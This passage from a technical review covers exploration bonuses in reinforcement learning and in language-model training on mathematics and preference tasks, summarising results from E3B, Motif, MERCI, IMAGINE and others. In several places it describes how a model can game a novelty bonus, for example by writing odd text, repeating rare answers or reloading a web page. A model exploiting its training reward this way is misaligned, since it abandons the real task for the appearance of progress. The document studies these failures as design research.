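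*Explore Beyond the Boundary Using Entropic Information* (2026) instead finds the border by comparing the novelty expected from each available action. Near the border, one action may have much higher expected novelty than the others, and the bonus is larger when these values are more uneven. The paper also proves a relationship between this measure and NovelD's difference in novelty.

### E3B: episodic counting without exact matches

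The first-visit rule fails if a clock or a flickering lamp makes every state look new. E3B, the method that Henaff and colleagues proposed in 2022, measures how much a state differs from the earlier states of the episode:

bonus = φ(s)ᵀ C⁻¹ φ(s), where C = λI + Σ φ(sᵢ)φ(sᵢ)ᵀ.

Here φ(s) is the state's list of features, which E3B learns with an inverse model, as the curiosity module does. The sum runs over the earlier states of the episode, I is the identity matrix, and λ is a constant that makes C invertible.

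Suppose there are two features, λ is 1, and the agent has visited a state with features (1, 0) nine times. C has 10 and 1 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. The agent earns a bonus of 1/10 = 0.1 for visiting the same state again, and 1 for visiting a state with features (0, 1). For a state with features (0.6, 0.8), which partly resembles the familiar one, it earns 0.36/10 + 0.64 ≈ 0.68. If every state had its own feature, the bonus would be roughly one over the number of visits to that state in the episode.

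On 16 MiniHack tasks, E3B received the whole observation, including the clock, and beat RND, the curiosity module and every version of NovelD overall. It did well on both navigation and skill tasks. It did significantly worse when the learned features were replaced with random ones or when C was calculated over all of training.

But because E3B resets every episode, the agent receives the bonus again in the next one, however well it knows the environment. With a fixed β, the mixed objective can therefore stay biased throughout training.

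### Which period suits which task

In *A Study of Global and Episodic Bonuses for Exploration in Contextual MDPs*, Henaff, Jiang and Raileanu (2023) compared the two periods directly. Their global bonus was 1/√n, with n counted over all of training, and their episodic bonus was 1 for the first visit in an episode. They also multiplied the two bonuses. In one task, the agent had to cross several rooms with lava walls that ended the episode on contact. They varied the number of different maps it trained on. The table shows average rewards over five runs. Without a bonus, rewards were close to zero.

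| Task | Bonus counts | Maps | Global | Episodic | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lava rooms | Positions | 1 | 0.99 | 0.83 | – |
| Lava rooms | Positions | 3 | 0.59 | 0.92 | – |
| Lava rooms | Positions | 5 | 0.23 | 0.98 | – |
| Lava rooms | Positions | 10 | 0.02 | 0.78 | – |
| Lava rooms | Positions | Unlimited | 0.00 | 0.87 | 0.83 |
| Corridors | Positions | 1 | 0.96 | 0.10 | 0.91 |
| Key and door | Messages | Unlimited | 0.97 | 0.89 | 0.99 |
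| Lava rooms | Messages | Unlimited | 0.99 | 0.59 | 0.97 |

When an agent trains on many maps, a bonus based on global visit counts for each position works poorly. The agent uses up the bonus for the top-left corner on maps where nothing is there, then gets no bonus for visiting that corner on the map where it contains the goal. An episodic bonus avoids this by resetting the counts at the start of each episode.

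The corridor task shows the opposite weakness, that of an episodic bonus. Suppose there are ten corridors, only one leads to a reward, and an episode is just long enough to walk down one of them. Every corridor earns the same episodic bonus, so the agent may choose a wrong one forever. A global bonus runs out in each corridor the agent explores, so the agent eventually tries the right one.

In the two lava-room rows with unlimited maps, the global bonus went from complete failure to near-perfect performance when it counted messages instead of positions. The message "The door opens!" signals progress on every map, whereas a pair of coordinates means something different on each. Henaff, Jiang and Raileanu therefore advise designers to ask how much the value of a given description varies between episodes. A global bonus should work if it varies little, but an episodic one is safer if it varies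 a lot.

The same pattern appeared with images. E3B beat RND in Habitat, a simulator of realistic homes where the agent started each episode in a different home. RND beat E3B in *Montezuma's Revenge*, where the map never changes. The product of the two bonuses nearly matched RND in *Montezuma's Revenge* and fell between the two in Habitat. These tests had only three runs each.

On the 16 MiniHack tasks, multiplying E3B's episodic bonus by the global bonus from RND or NovelD significantly improved the median score, while adding them did not improve it meaningfully. Henaff and colleagues (2023) suggest that adding helps less because only the global bonus shrinks during training. If two states both have an episodic bonus of 1 and their global bonuses are 0.01 and 0.001, the sums are almost identical, but one product is still ten times the other. The product also shrinks during training, unlike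 E3B's bonus alone, so it should bias the final policy less.

### What the agent has already learned

An observation can be familiar even though the agent's situation has changed. In the invisible-path task, an agent returned to the start after a wrong step sees a familiar square, but it has learned one more square to avoid. E3B and NovelD measure only how novel the current observation is, so their bonuses don't reflect what the agent has learned.

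*Reward Structure Shapes the Interaction Between Episodic Exploration and Neural Memory* tested two bonuses, E3B and NovelD, with six networks, one of them without memory, in three environments. When the invisible-path task rewarded only success, the two bonuses helped about equally. GatedDeltaNet's success rate rose from 17% to 63% with E3B and 59% with NovelD. The success rate of LSTM, an older type of memory, rose only from 14% to 17% with E3B and 19% with NovelD.

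When the task also rewarded progress, E3B lowered the success rates of four of the five networks with memory, including RetNet and GRU, while NovelD clearly lowered only GRU's. The paper's explanation is that E3B gives a bonus at every step, which interferes with the task reward, while NovelD gives one only on some first visits.

Another possible explanation is that the same β produced bonuses of very different sizes. In the version of the task with a penalty for wrong steps, E3B's bonus per step was 2.6 times the penalty, while NovelD's was 0.3 times.

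In the third environment, where the agent has to reproduce a dictated sequence, neither bonus changed any network's success rate by more than 8 points. The agent can't influence what it sees during the dictation, so it has nothing to seek out.

### Counting descriptions in words

Messages worked well in some of these tasks because they group together states that differ only trivially. *Improving Intrinsic Exploration with Language Abstractions* (Mu, Zhong and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of an agent that has to make an omelette. The agent can find plenty of new states by touring the house, but it would do better to stay in the kitchen and use the stove.

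L-NovelD keeps the ordinary NovelD bonus and adds a second one that applies the same formula to descriptions of the states. The environment supplies these descriptions, which are always true but mostly irrelevant to the task. In MiniGrid, an agent needs only 6 to 12 of the 652 possible descriptions to complete a task.

Over 13 tasks in MiniGrid and MiniHack, with five runs each, L-NovelD's average reward was 0.35 higher than NovelD's, an improvement of 85%. The advantage tended to grow with the size of the environment, because the number of states grew much faster than the number of messages. An agent that received a fixed reward for every message failed to learn, so the messages helped only when combined with a measure of novelty.

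L-NovelD did about as well when Mu and colleagues replaced each message with an arbitrary label, so the meaning of the words contributed little. A designer who can group states usefully in some other way may not need language.

### Asking a language model what is worth doing

An agent still can't tell from a description in words alone which new events are useful. A language model can judge this, and researchers have tried using one in several roles.

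*Guiding Pretraining in Reinforcement Learning with Large Language Models* (Du, Watkins and colleagues, 2023) uses a language model to suggest goals. The method, ELLM, prompts the model with a description of the agent's surroundings to get suggestions for what to do next. A second model compares each suggestion with a description of what the agent then does. The agent earns a bonus if the two match closely enough, but only once per goal per episode.

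In tests without any task reward in Crafter, a two-dimensional game similar to *Minecraft*, the ELLM agent unlocked about six achievements per episode, while agents with RND and two other novelty bonuses averaged fewer than three. One of those two bonuses, like ELLM's, rewarded each goal only once per episode, but it covered every goal the game could express, including senseless ones such as drinking a tree. ELLM's advantage over it suggests that the language model's choice of goals mattered, not just the use of goals. An agent rewarded only for sensible goals from the game's own list unlocked nine achievements.

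Klissarov, D'Oro and colleagues (2023), in *Motif*, used a language model as a judge instead. Llama 2 compared pairs of *NetHack* messages and chose the better event in each pair. A smaller network learned from these choices to give any message a score r, and the bonus was

r / Nᵏ,

where N is the number of times the message has appeared in the episode and k is a constant. Messages with scores below a threshold earned nothing.

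An agent trained on this bonus alone got a higher game score than an agent trained on the score itself, and an agent trained on both did better still. In two tasks where the agent earned a reward only on reaching the third or fourth level of the dungeon, RND never succeeded, while Motif made significant progress. E3B and NovelD were no better than RND.

*Automated Rewards via LLM-Generated Progress Functions* (2024) gives the language model a third role, writing functions that measure progress. The training system counts states by their progress, and this count replaces RND inside NovelD. On eight MiniGrid tasks, with four runs each, the agent reached a set task reward with fewer samples than it needed with RND. This is a fairly clean comparison with an unguided measure of novelty, because the rest of NovelD stayed the same.

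### When the adviser is wrong

These results show that guidance can make exploration more useful, but not that it prevents drift from the task. Du and colleagues trained their exploring agents with no task reward for the bonus to compete with. When they later trained for particular tasks, continuing with the same policy worked poorly in Crafter. They had more success training a new agent that took half of its exploratory actions from the old policy, which kept the bonus out of the new agent's reward.

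Motif is a more direct test, with mixed results. In the easiest dungeon task, where the agent only had to reach the second level, Motif learned faster than RND but ended with a lower success rate. Klissarov and colleagues also describe "misalignment by composition", in which a bonus that leads to sensible behaviour on its own makes the agent misaligned with the task when combined with the task reward.

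The bonuses from Motif and ELLM also don't fade over training. Motif's scores stay fixed and its counts reset with each episode, while ELLM rewards the same goals again in each new episode. L-NovelD differs because it measures the novelty of messages over all of training.

The agent also earns bonuses for achieving goals that the language model suggested by mistake. In Crafter, 16.4% of the model's suggested goals violated common sense, but these made up 32.4% of the goals for which the agent earned a bonus. If the agent had achieved senseless and sensible goals equally often, the senseless ones would have made up about 20%. Perhaps they were easier, since sensible goals can require materials that the agent has to collect first.

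Du and colleagues found a similar effect in Housekeep, a simulation in which a robot tidies a room. The ELLM agent did much better in the two rooms where the language model recognised 86% and 88% of the correct places for objects than in the other two, where it recognised 50% and 67%. The error rates are probably lower now, because newer language models are far better than those used in these experiments, and Du and colleagues report that larger models gave considerably better suggestions.

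A language model's omissions can do more lasting damage than its bad suggestions. The model never suggested making a wooden pickaxe, a key skill in Crafter, so the agent got no bonus for learning it. Du and colleagues propose adding RND to the bonus to cover such gaps, but this would again reward novelty unrelated to the task.

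## Do exploration bonuses help language models learn their tasks?

A language model can advise an agent that explores or be that agent itself. Exploration bonuses have raised the scores of fairly small language models on mathematics tests, often by two or three percentage points. Most of the methods behind these gains limit the bonus in some way, and when experimenters removed an important limit, the gain disappeared.

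### How a language model learns from a checker

*Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) describes language-model training in reinforcement learning terms. The state is the prompt plus the text written so far, an action is the next token (a word or part of a word), and an episode is one complete answer. The next state is always the old text plus the new token, so only the model's own choices are random. The task reward comes from either a program that checks the final answer or a reward model (a network trained to predict which answers people prefer), and it usually arrives at the end of the episode.

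A common training algorithm, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), needs no value function. The model writes a group of answers to each question, and the training system calculates

advantage = (reward − group average) / group standard deviation.

It then makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and the others less likely. If 2 of 8 answers are correct and earn a reward of 1 while the rest earn 0, each correct answer has an advantage of 1.73 and each wrong one has an advantage of −0.58. If all 8 are wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from that question. A hard question is therefore like the chain of 20 choices, where the agent gets no guidance until it first succeeds by chance.

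### How training can narrow the range of answers

Researchers measure success in two ways. Pass@1 is the probability that a single sampled answer is correct, and pass@k is the probability that at least one of k sampled answers is correct. If each answer to a question is correct with probability p,

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ.

Training can raise a model's pass@1 while lowering its pass@32. Suppose a model answers each of two questions correctly 10% of the time. Its pass@1 is 10% and its pass@32 is about 97%. If training raises its success rate on the first question to 60% but lowers it to zero on the second, its pass@1 rises to 30% and its pass@32 falls to 50%.

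Song, Kempe and Munos (2025), in *Outcome-based Exploration for LLM Reasoning*, found a similar effect on the training questions themselves. They compared training with GRPO to sampling the same number of answers from the model before training. GRPO solved questions faster at first but eventually solved fewer. It also produced fewer different answers on questions it had not yet solved. GRPO gets no signal from those questions, so the loss of variety must have spread from the questions it had solved.

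More training can make this worse. In *Count Counts* (2025), Zhang, Li and colleagues extended a GRPO run on mathematics from 120 to 260 steps. Average accuracy per answer rose slightly, from 40.5% to 41.0%, but average pass@k fell from 65.2% to 61.6%. (The paper prints 65.8%, but its six scores average 65.2%.)

### Rewarding randomness

The simplest remedy is an entropy bonus, which rewards the model for spreading its probability over many possible next tokens:

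H = −Σ π(v) log π(v),

where π(v) is the probability of token v. This bonus has no memory of what the model has already tried. Zhang and colleagues show that it leads to a softened form of ε-greedy, in which the model picks inferior tokens more often if they are nearly as good as the best one. The randomness enters one token at a time, so it doesn't help the model stick to an unusual line of reasoning.

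In *CDE* (2025), Dai, Song and colleagues point out that the entropy at a given step is also the same whichever token the model picks. They propose rewarding the model for answers it considered unlikely. Suppose it gives one token a probability of 90% and another 10%. The entropy is 0.325 whichever token it picks, but the surprise, −log π, is 0.105 for the likely token and 2.303 for the unlikely one. The two bonuses are equal on average, but only the surprise bonus is larger for the unlikely token.

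### Counting final answers

Mathematics questions have a convenient property for count-based bonuses. Song and colleagues found that, even with a large number of samples, the model produced fewer than 50 different final answers per question on average. They could therefore keep an exact table of counts, which is impossible for Atari screens. If N is the number of times the model has given an answer to a question, the bonus is

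min(1, 1/√N),

multiplied by β and added to the advantage. They exclude the final answer's own tokens from the update, so that training can't reward the model merely for writing a different number at the end.

This bonus helped the models solve more training questions, but it didn't consistently improve their test scores, probably because 1/√N fades too slowly here. A checker always grades the same answer the same way, so one try is enough to show that an answer is wrong. Song and colleagues suspect that returning to known wrong answers hurts performance on new questions.

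Song and colleagues' best fix was to subtract a constant from the bonus. With a constant of 0.5, an answer earns a bonus the first three times, nothing the fourth time and a penalty after that. But if all the answers in a group are correct, their advantages are zero, so the penalty would push the model away from the right answer. Song and colleagues therefore drop the bonus for such groups. With these changes, the bonus consistently improved the test scores of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen-2.5-7B-Base, each trained three times.

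Even so, the model can earn the full count-based bonus by giving the same rare answer eight times in one group, which doesn't help pass@k. A second method penalises repetition within the group instead:

bonus = −(number of other answers in the group that match) / (group size).

If five of eight answers are 12, two are 7 and one is 30, the penalty is 0.5 for 12, 0.125 for 7 and 0 for 30. On unsolved questions, the penalty raised the average number of different answers in a group of eight from 4.8 to 5.4. On solved questions, the average stayed at about 2.3, so the penalty didn't push the model away from answers it had got right. By the end of training, the model had better pass@k for large k with the group penalty than with the count-based bonus, but had solved fewer training questions. A model could avoid the penalty by giving the same eight different wrong answers in every group.

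Counting answers also relies on the assumption that an update on one line of reasoning carries over to others with the same answer. Grouping lines of reasoning by answer helps if this holds, but Song and colleagues prove that grouping by itself need not speed up learning at all.

### Measuring novelty in the reasoning

Counting final answers doesn't capture how the model reached them. Dai and colleagues first tried to count lines of reasoning with SimHash, the method that turns states into short codes. Most answers got the same code or a neighbouring one, so the counts barely distinguished them.

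*Representation-Based Exploration for Language Models* (2025) measures novelty from the model's hidden states, the numbers that the network calculates while processing text, rather than by sorting answers into cells. It summarizes each answer's hidden states, reduces the summary to 512 numbers with a random projection, and applies the same kind of formula as E3B. The paper argues that hidden states bring the model's existing knowledge into the measure. In training, the method adds the resulting bonus directly to the reward.

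Zhang and colleagues' method, MERCI, applies the coin-flip network to the hidden states of a second copy of the language model. The network's output for each token estimates 1/N. MERCI sums these estimates over selected tokens, divides by the answer's length and takes the square root:

bonus = √(sum of 1/N estimates / length).

In theory, it matters whether the sum is taken before or after the square root, because each 1/N stands for a variance, and the variances of independent errors add up. Over 900 steps with a variance of 1 each, the standard deviation of the total is 30, but adding up the standard deviations of the steps gives 900. A bonus that added standard deviations would greatly overstate what the model could learn from long answers.

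MERCI also has several limits:

- It selects only the 30% of tokens with the highest estimates, and only where several occur in a row.
- It ignores text unrelated to the problem, such as pointless repetition, unnecessary computer code and rare characters.
- It compares each answer's bonus with the group average and sets negative results to zero.
- The bonus can change an advantage by at most half. An advantage of 1 can rise to 1.5, and one of −1 can rise to −0.5, so a wrong answer never becomes a good one.

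Without the second limit, average accuracy per answer fell from 42.2% to 38.9%, below the 40.5% of GRPO alone. This looks like drift, since a language model can earn the bonus by writing odd text instead of solving the problem. Adding up standard deviations instead of variances lowered accuracy only to 41.9%, so the hand-written rule about irrelevant text mattered much more in this test than the theoretical correction.

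### Rewarding novel mistakes

IMAGINE, the method in *Navigate the Unknown* (Gao, Pan and colleagues, 2025), uses RND and gives the predictor the question and the complete answer as one input. Feeding in every partial answer would have biased the predictor towards short texts. Five answers of 253 to 701 tokens, for example, would produce 2,434 inputs. All five would contribute openings of up to 253 tokens, but only the longest would contribute any longer than 549.

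IMAGINE gives the bonus only to wrong answers, so the model has no incentive to vary a solution that already works. As it improves, it makes fewer mistakes and collects less bonus. The training system adds the bonus after it has calculated the advantages:

new advantage = old advantage + RND error / standard deviation of RND errors.

If the method added the bonus to the reward before computing advantages, large novelty bonuses for wrong answers could push a correct answer below the group average. Adding the bonus afterwards can't lower any answer's advantage. However, this formula doesn't cap the bonus. In the earlier group with two correct answers, a wrong answer has an advantage of −0.58 before the bonus, so any bonus above 0.58 makes training reinforce that answer.

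### Curiosity from the model's own uncertainty

Dai and colleagues calculate their surprise bonus, B, as the average of −log π over the tokens of an answer. They limit it by the size of the task reward r:

total reward = r + β × min(|r|/κ, αB),

where α scales the surprise and κ sets the cap. With suitable settings, the bonus can't turn a negative reward into a positive one. Among correct answers, the bonus favours those the model thought unlikely. Among wrong answers, it leaves the largest penalty on those the model was most confident about. In ordinary GRPO training, the model was at first more confident in its correct answers than in its wrong ones, but this difference eventually vanished. With the bonus, it remained.

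A surprise bonus doesn't shrink as reliably as a count-based one, because the model can keep earning it by staying unpredictable. Dai and colleagues therefore lower β during training. The table shows average accuracy on four mathematics tests under different schedules for β.

| Schedule for β | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| No bonus | 48.2% |
| Constant | 48.2% |
| Linear decay | 48.7% |
| Cosine decay | 49.7% |
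| High at first, then a sudden drop | 50.6% |

With a constant weight, the bonus had no net benefit. The model's answers stayed unpredictable, but the bonus lowered pass@16 on all three tests where Dai and colleagues measured it, for example from 91.1% to 84.6% on AMC23, a set of competition problems.

The second bonus needs a value function, so it works with PPO but not GRPO. Several value heads learn from different samples of the data, and the bonus is the standard deviation of their predictions. This resembles ensemble disagreement, except that the heads predict the task reward, not the next state. The disagreement shrank steadily during training, as a count-based bonus would.

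### When every answer is wrong

The model needs exploration most when it can't yet solve a question. The table shows how each method's formula treats a group of eight wrong answers, assuming a task reward of −1 for each.

| Method | Effect on the eight answers |
|---|---|
| GRPO alone | None |
| Answer counts minus 0.5 | Rare answers become more likely, common ones less likely |
| MERCI | None |
| Surprise bonus with GRPO | Surprising answers become more likely, the others less likely |
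| IMAGINE | Training reinforces all eight, the most novel ones most |

MERCI caps its bonus at a fraction of the original advantage. This keeps the model on the task, but it also removes the bonus from the questions that most resemble *Montezuma's Revenge*, where the original advantage is zero. MERCI can still help indirectly on these questions if reasoning habits learned on easier ones carry over.

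The surprise bonus has the opposite problem. Suppose half the answers have a total reward of −0.99 and the other half −0.98. After GRPO divides by the standard deviation, their advantages are −1 and 1, as large as if half the answers had been correct. β cancels out, as it did when PPO normalised its advantages before the first task reward. This may be one reason dropping the bonus suddenly worked better than fading it out.

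### How much the scores improved

The next table gives average accuracy per answer. GSM8K contains school-level word problems, and in Countdown-4 the model must combine four numbers to reach a target. AIME is an American mathematics competition for strong school students. Spider tests whether a model can write database queries. DAPO is a variant of GRPO.

| Bonus | Model and algorithm | Test | Without bonus | With bonus |
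|---|---|---|---|---|
| MERCI | Qwen2.5-Math-7B, GRPO | Six mathematics tests | 40.5% | 42.2% |
| MERCI | Qwen2.5-Math-7B, DAPO | Six mathematics tests | 42.2% | 44.9% |
| MERCI | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, GRPO | Spider | 74.7% | 78.0% |
| Surprise | Qwen3-4B-Base, GRPO | Four mathematics tests | 48.2% | 50.6% |
| Disagreement, four heads | Qwen3-4B-Base, PPO | Four mathematics tests | 46.5% | 48.5% |
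| IMAGINE | Qwen2.5-3B, GRPO | GSM8K | 80.8% | 82.5% |
| IMAGINE | Qwen2.5-3B, GRPO | Countdown-4 | 38.7% | 47.4% |
| IMAGINE | Qwen2.5-3B, GRPO | AIME 2024 | 30.0% | 36.7% |

All the changes are positive, but some were measured on very few problems. The abstract of *Navigate the Unknown* reports a 22.23% improvement on AIME 2024. That test has 30 problems, so the improvement is 11 correct answers instead of 9. If the 30 problems are a random sample of similar ones, the standard error of a 30% score is about 8 percentage points, which is more than the gain. The Countdown-4 result is stronger evidence, because Gao and colleagues averaged it over five runs and the gain exceeded the standard deviation of either method.

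AIME also had the largest effect on MERCI's pass@k results with GRPO. With 256 attempts per problem, the model solved 18 problems instead of 15 on AIME 2025 and 24 instead of 23 on AIME 2024. Pass@k fell slightly on three of the other four tests and rose on one. The average gain of about two points therefore comes entirely from four AIME problems. The gain in accuracy per answer is more convincing because it appeared on all six tests.

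Higher scores don't necessarily mean that the bonus preserved variety. On AIME 2024, IMAGINE's pass@8 was 36.7%, the same as its pass@1, so eight attempts solved no more problems than one. On Spider, at least one of 16 queries was correct 94.6% of the time before training and 82.9% after GRPO. GRPO with MERCI reached 85.6%, making up less than a quarter of the drop.

These results support only the claim that carefully limited bonuses can help models with about 3 to 8 billion parameters learn tasks whose answers a program can check. They don't show that larger models would benefit as much, or that a bonus tuned for competition mathematics would suit other tasks. The Spider result is the main evidence here from outside mathematics, and the task reward in that experiment also gave partial credit for nearly correct queries.

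### Rewarding the best answer in a group

A designer who wants a high pass@k can also train for it directly, without a novelty bonus. Takashiro, Nishimori and colleagues (2026), in *On Advantage Estimates for Max@K Policy Gradients*, object that bonuses add a second objective, which the designer has to balance carefully against the task. Their method credits each answer with the amount by which it beats the best of K − 1 others:

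credit = max(reward − best other reward, 0).

The method averages how much each answer adds over the possible choices of other answers, then subtracts a baseline so that the credits in a group sum to zero. If only one of eight answers is correct, it gets a large credit, but when all eight are correct, none adds anything, so training stops pushing the model towards them.

Averaged over five mathematics tests, this method improved pass@256 by 5.2% for Qwen2.5-Math-7B and 2.4% for Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, compared with an earlier method for the same objective. It also outperformed GRPO and an entropy-based method. Because the credit depends only on the task reward, the model gets no credit for irrelevant novelty. But if all the answers are wrong, every credit is zero, so the method helps preserve variety but doesn't reward the search for a first correct answer.

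### Exploration when people judge the answers

For many tasks there is no checker. In preference-based training, people or a reward model compare pairs of answers. The training system fits a reward function to these comparisons, then trains the policy to maximise

average reward − τ × KL(policy, reference).

The reference is usually the model before this stage of training, and τ sets the penalty for moving away from it. The new policy then generates more answers for comparison, and the cycle repeats. If the reference almost never generates the best kind of answer, nobody judges answers of that kind.

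Several earlier methods tried to solve this by making the reward function optimistic. They fit it to the comparisons while also rewarding it for a high value of

bonus = the highest possible (average reward − τ × KL).

Li, Oh and Li (2025), in *General Exploratory Bonus for Optimistic Exploration in RLHF*, prove that this bonus doesn't produce exploration. If two answers have rewards of 2 and 1, training can raise them to 12 and 11. The bonus rises by 10, but the difference between the rewards stays the same, so the fit to the comparisons and the best policy don't change, and the model behaves as it would without the bonus.

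The bonus does harm with some other measures of distance from the reference. With forward KL divergence, for example, the bonus becomes the average of log(policy probability / reference probability) over the reference's answers. This average is highest when the policy is identical to the reference, so the bonus pulls the model back towards the answers it already gives.

Li and colleagues require a bonus to push harder for an answer the more rarely the model has sampled it. In practice, they use the reference's probabilities to judge which answers are rare. One of their bonuses is

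−(average policy probability of answers drawn from the reference).

If the reference model gives one answer half the time and another 1% of the time, the bonus pushes the first down with a strength of 0.5 and the second with a strength of 0.01, which shifts probability towards rare answers. To keep the model on the task, the bonus is applied only to answers that lost their comparison, so it doesn't push down the preferred ones.

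The next table shows how often answers from a model trained with the usual KL penalty beat those it gave before training. DPO, which trains the policy directly on preferences, is the comparison without a bonus. SELM, XPO and VPO are earlier methods with exploration bonuses.

| Method | Mistral-Instruct-v0.3 | Llama-3-8B-SFT |
|---|---|---|
| DPO, no bonus | 78.4% | 73.1% |
| Earlier bonus, exactly as in the theory | 78.4% | 73.1% |
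| SELM | 77.6% | 74.2% |
| XPO | 79.7% | 72.4% |
| VPO | 78.6% | 71.6% |
| New bonus, three versions | 79.7–81.0% | 74.3–75.0% |

The theoretical version of the earlier bonus made no difference, as expected from the proof. But the criticism applies less to SELM, XPO and VPO in practice. Their code uses approximations that, as Li and colleagues show, turn the bonuses into special cases of the new framework. The best new version beat the best earlier method by only about one percentage point on each model.

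The gain from the bonuses was larger when correct answers were rare. Li and colleagues took a set of mathematics problems and removed those that Qwen2.5-7B could solve within two attempts. After training on the rest, average pass@16 on three tests was 56.9% with DPO and between 61.9% and 62.8% with the new bonuses. Performance was stable when the bonus was between a millionth and a hundredth of the size of the main training loss, but fell when the bonus was much larger.

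One weakness is that the reference model stays fixed. An answer it rarely gives still counts as rare after the model being trained has tried it many times, so the bonus doesn't track what that model has learned. Rare answers also include nonsense, which the comparisons have to rule out.

### Longer tasks

In most of these experiments, the model gets one question and gives one answer. Song and colleagues expect exploration to matter more when a model has to act over several turns, but they didn't test this. The simulated chemistry experiment described earlier gives their view some support, since the language-model agent's final performance fell without its bonus. Yang and colleagues note that some researchers expect methods with a value function to do better on long tasks. These methods could also use disagreement between value heads as a bonus.

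Longer tasks would also bring back the noisy-TV problem, which mathematics questions avoid. Zhang and colleagues derive MERCI for a model that doesn't interact with an unpredictable outside world. An agent that browses the web reads text it didn't write, and that text may change between visits. If its bonus counts every new headline or advertisement as novel, the agent could earn more reward by reloading the page than by finishing the task.
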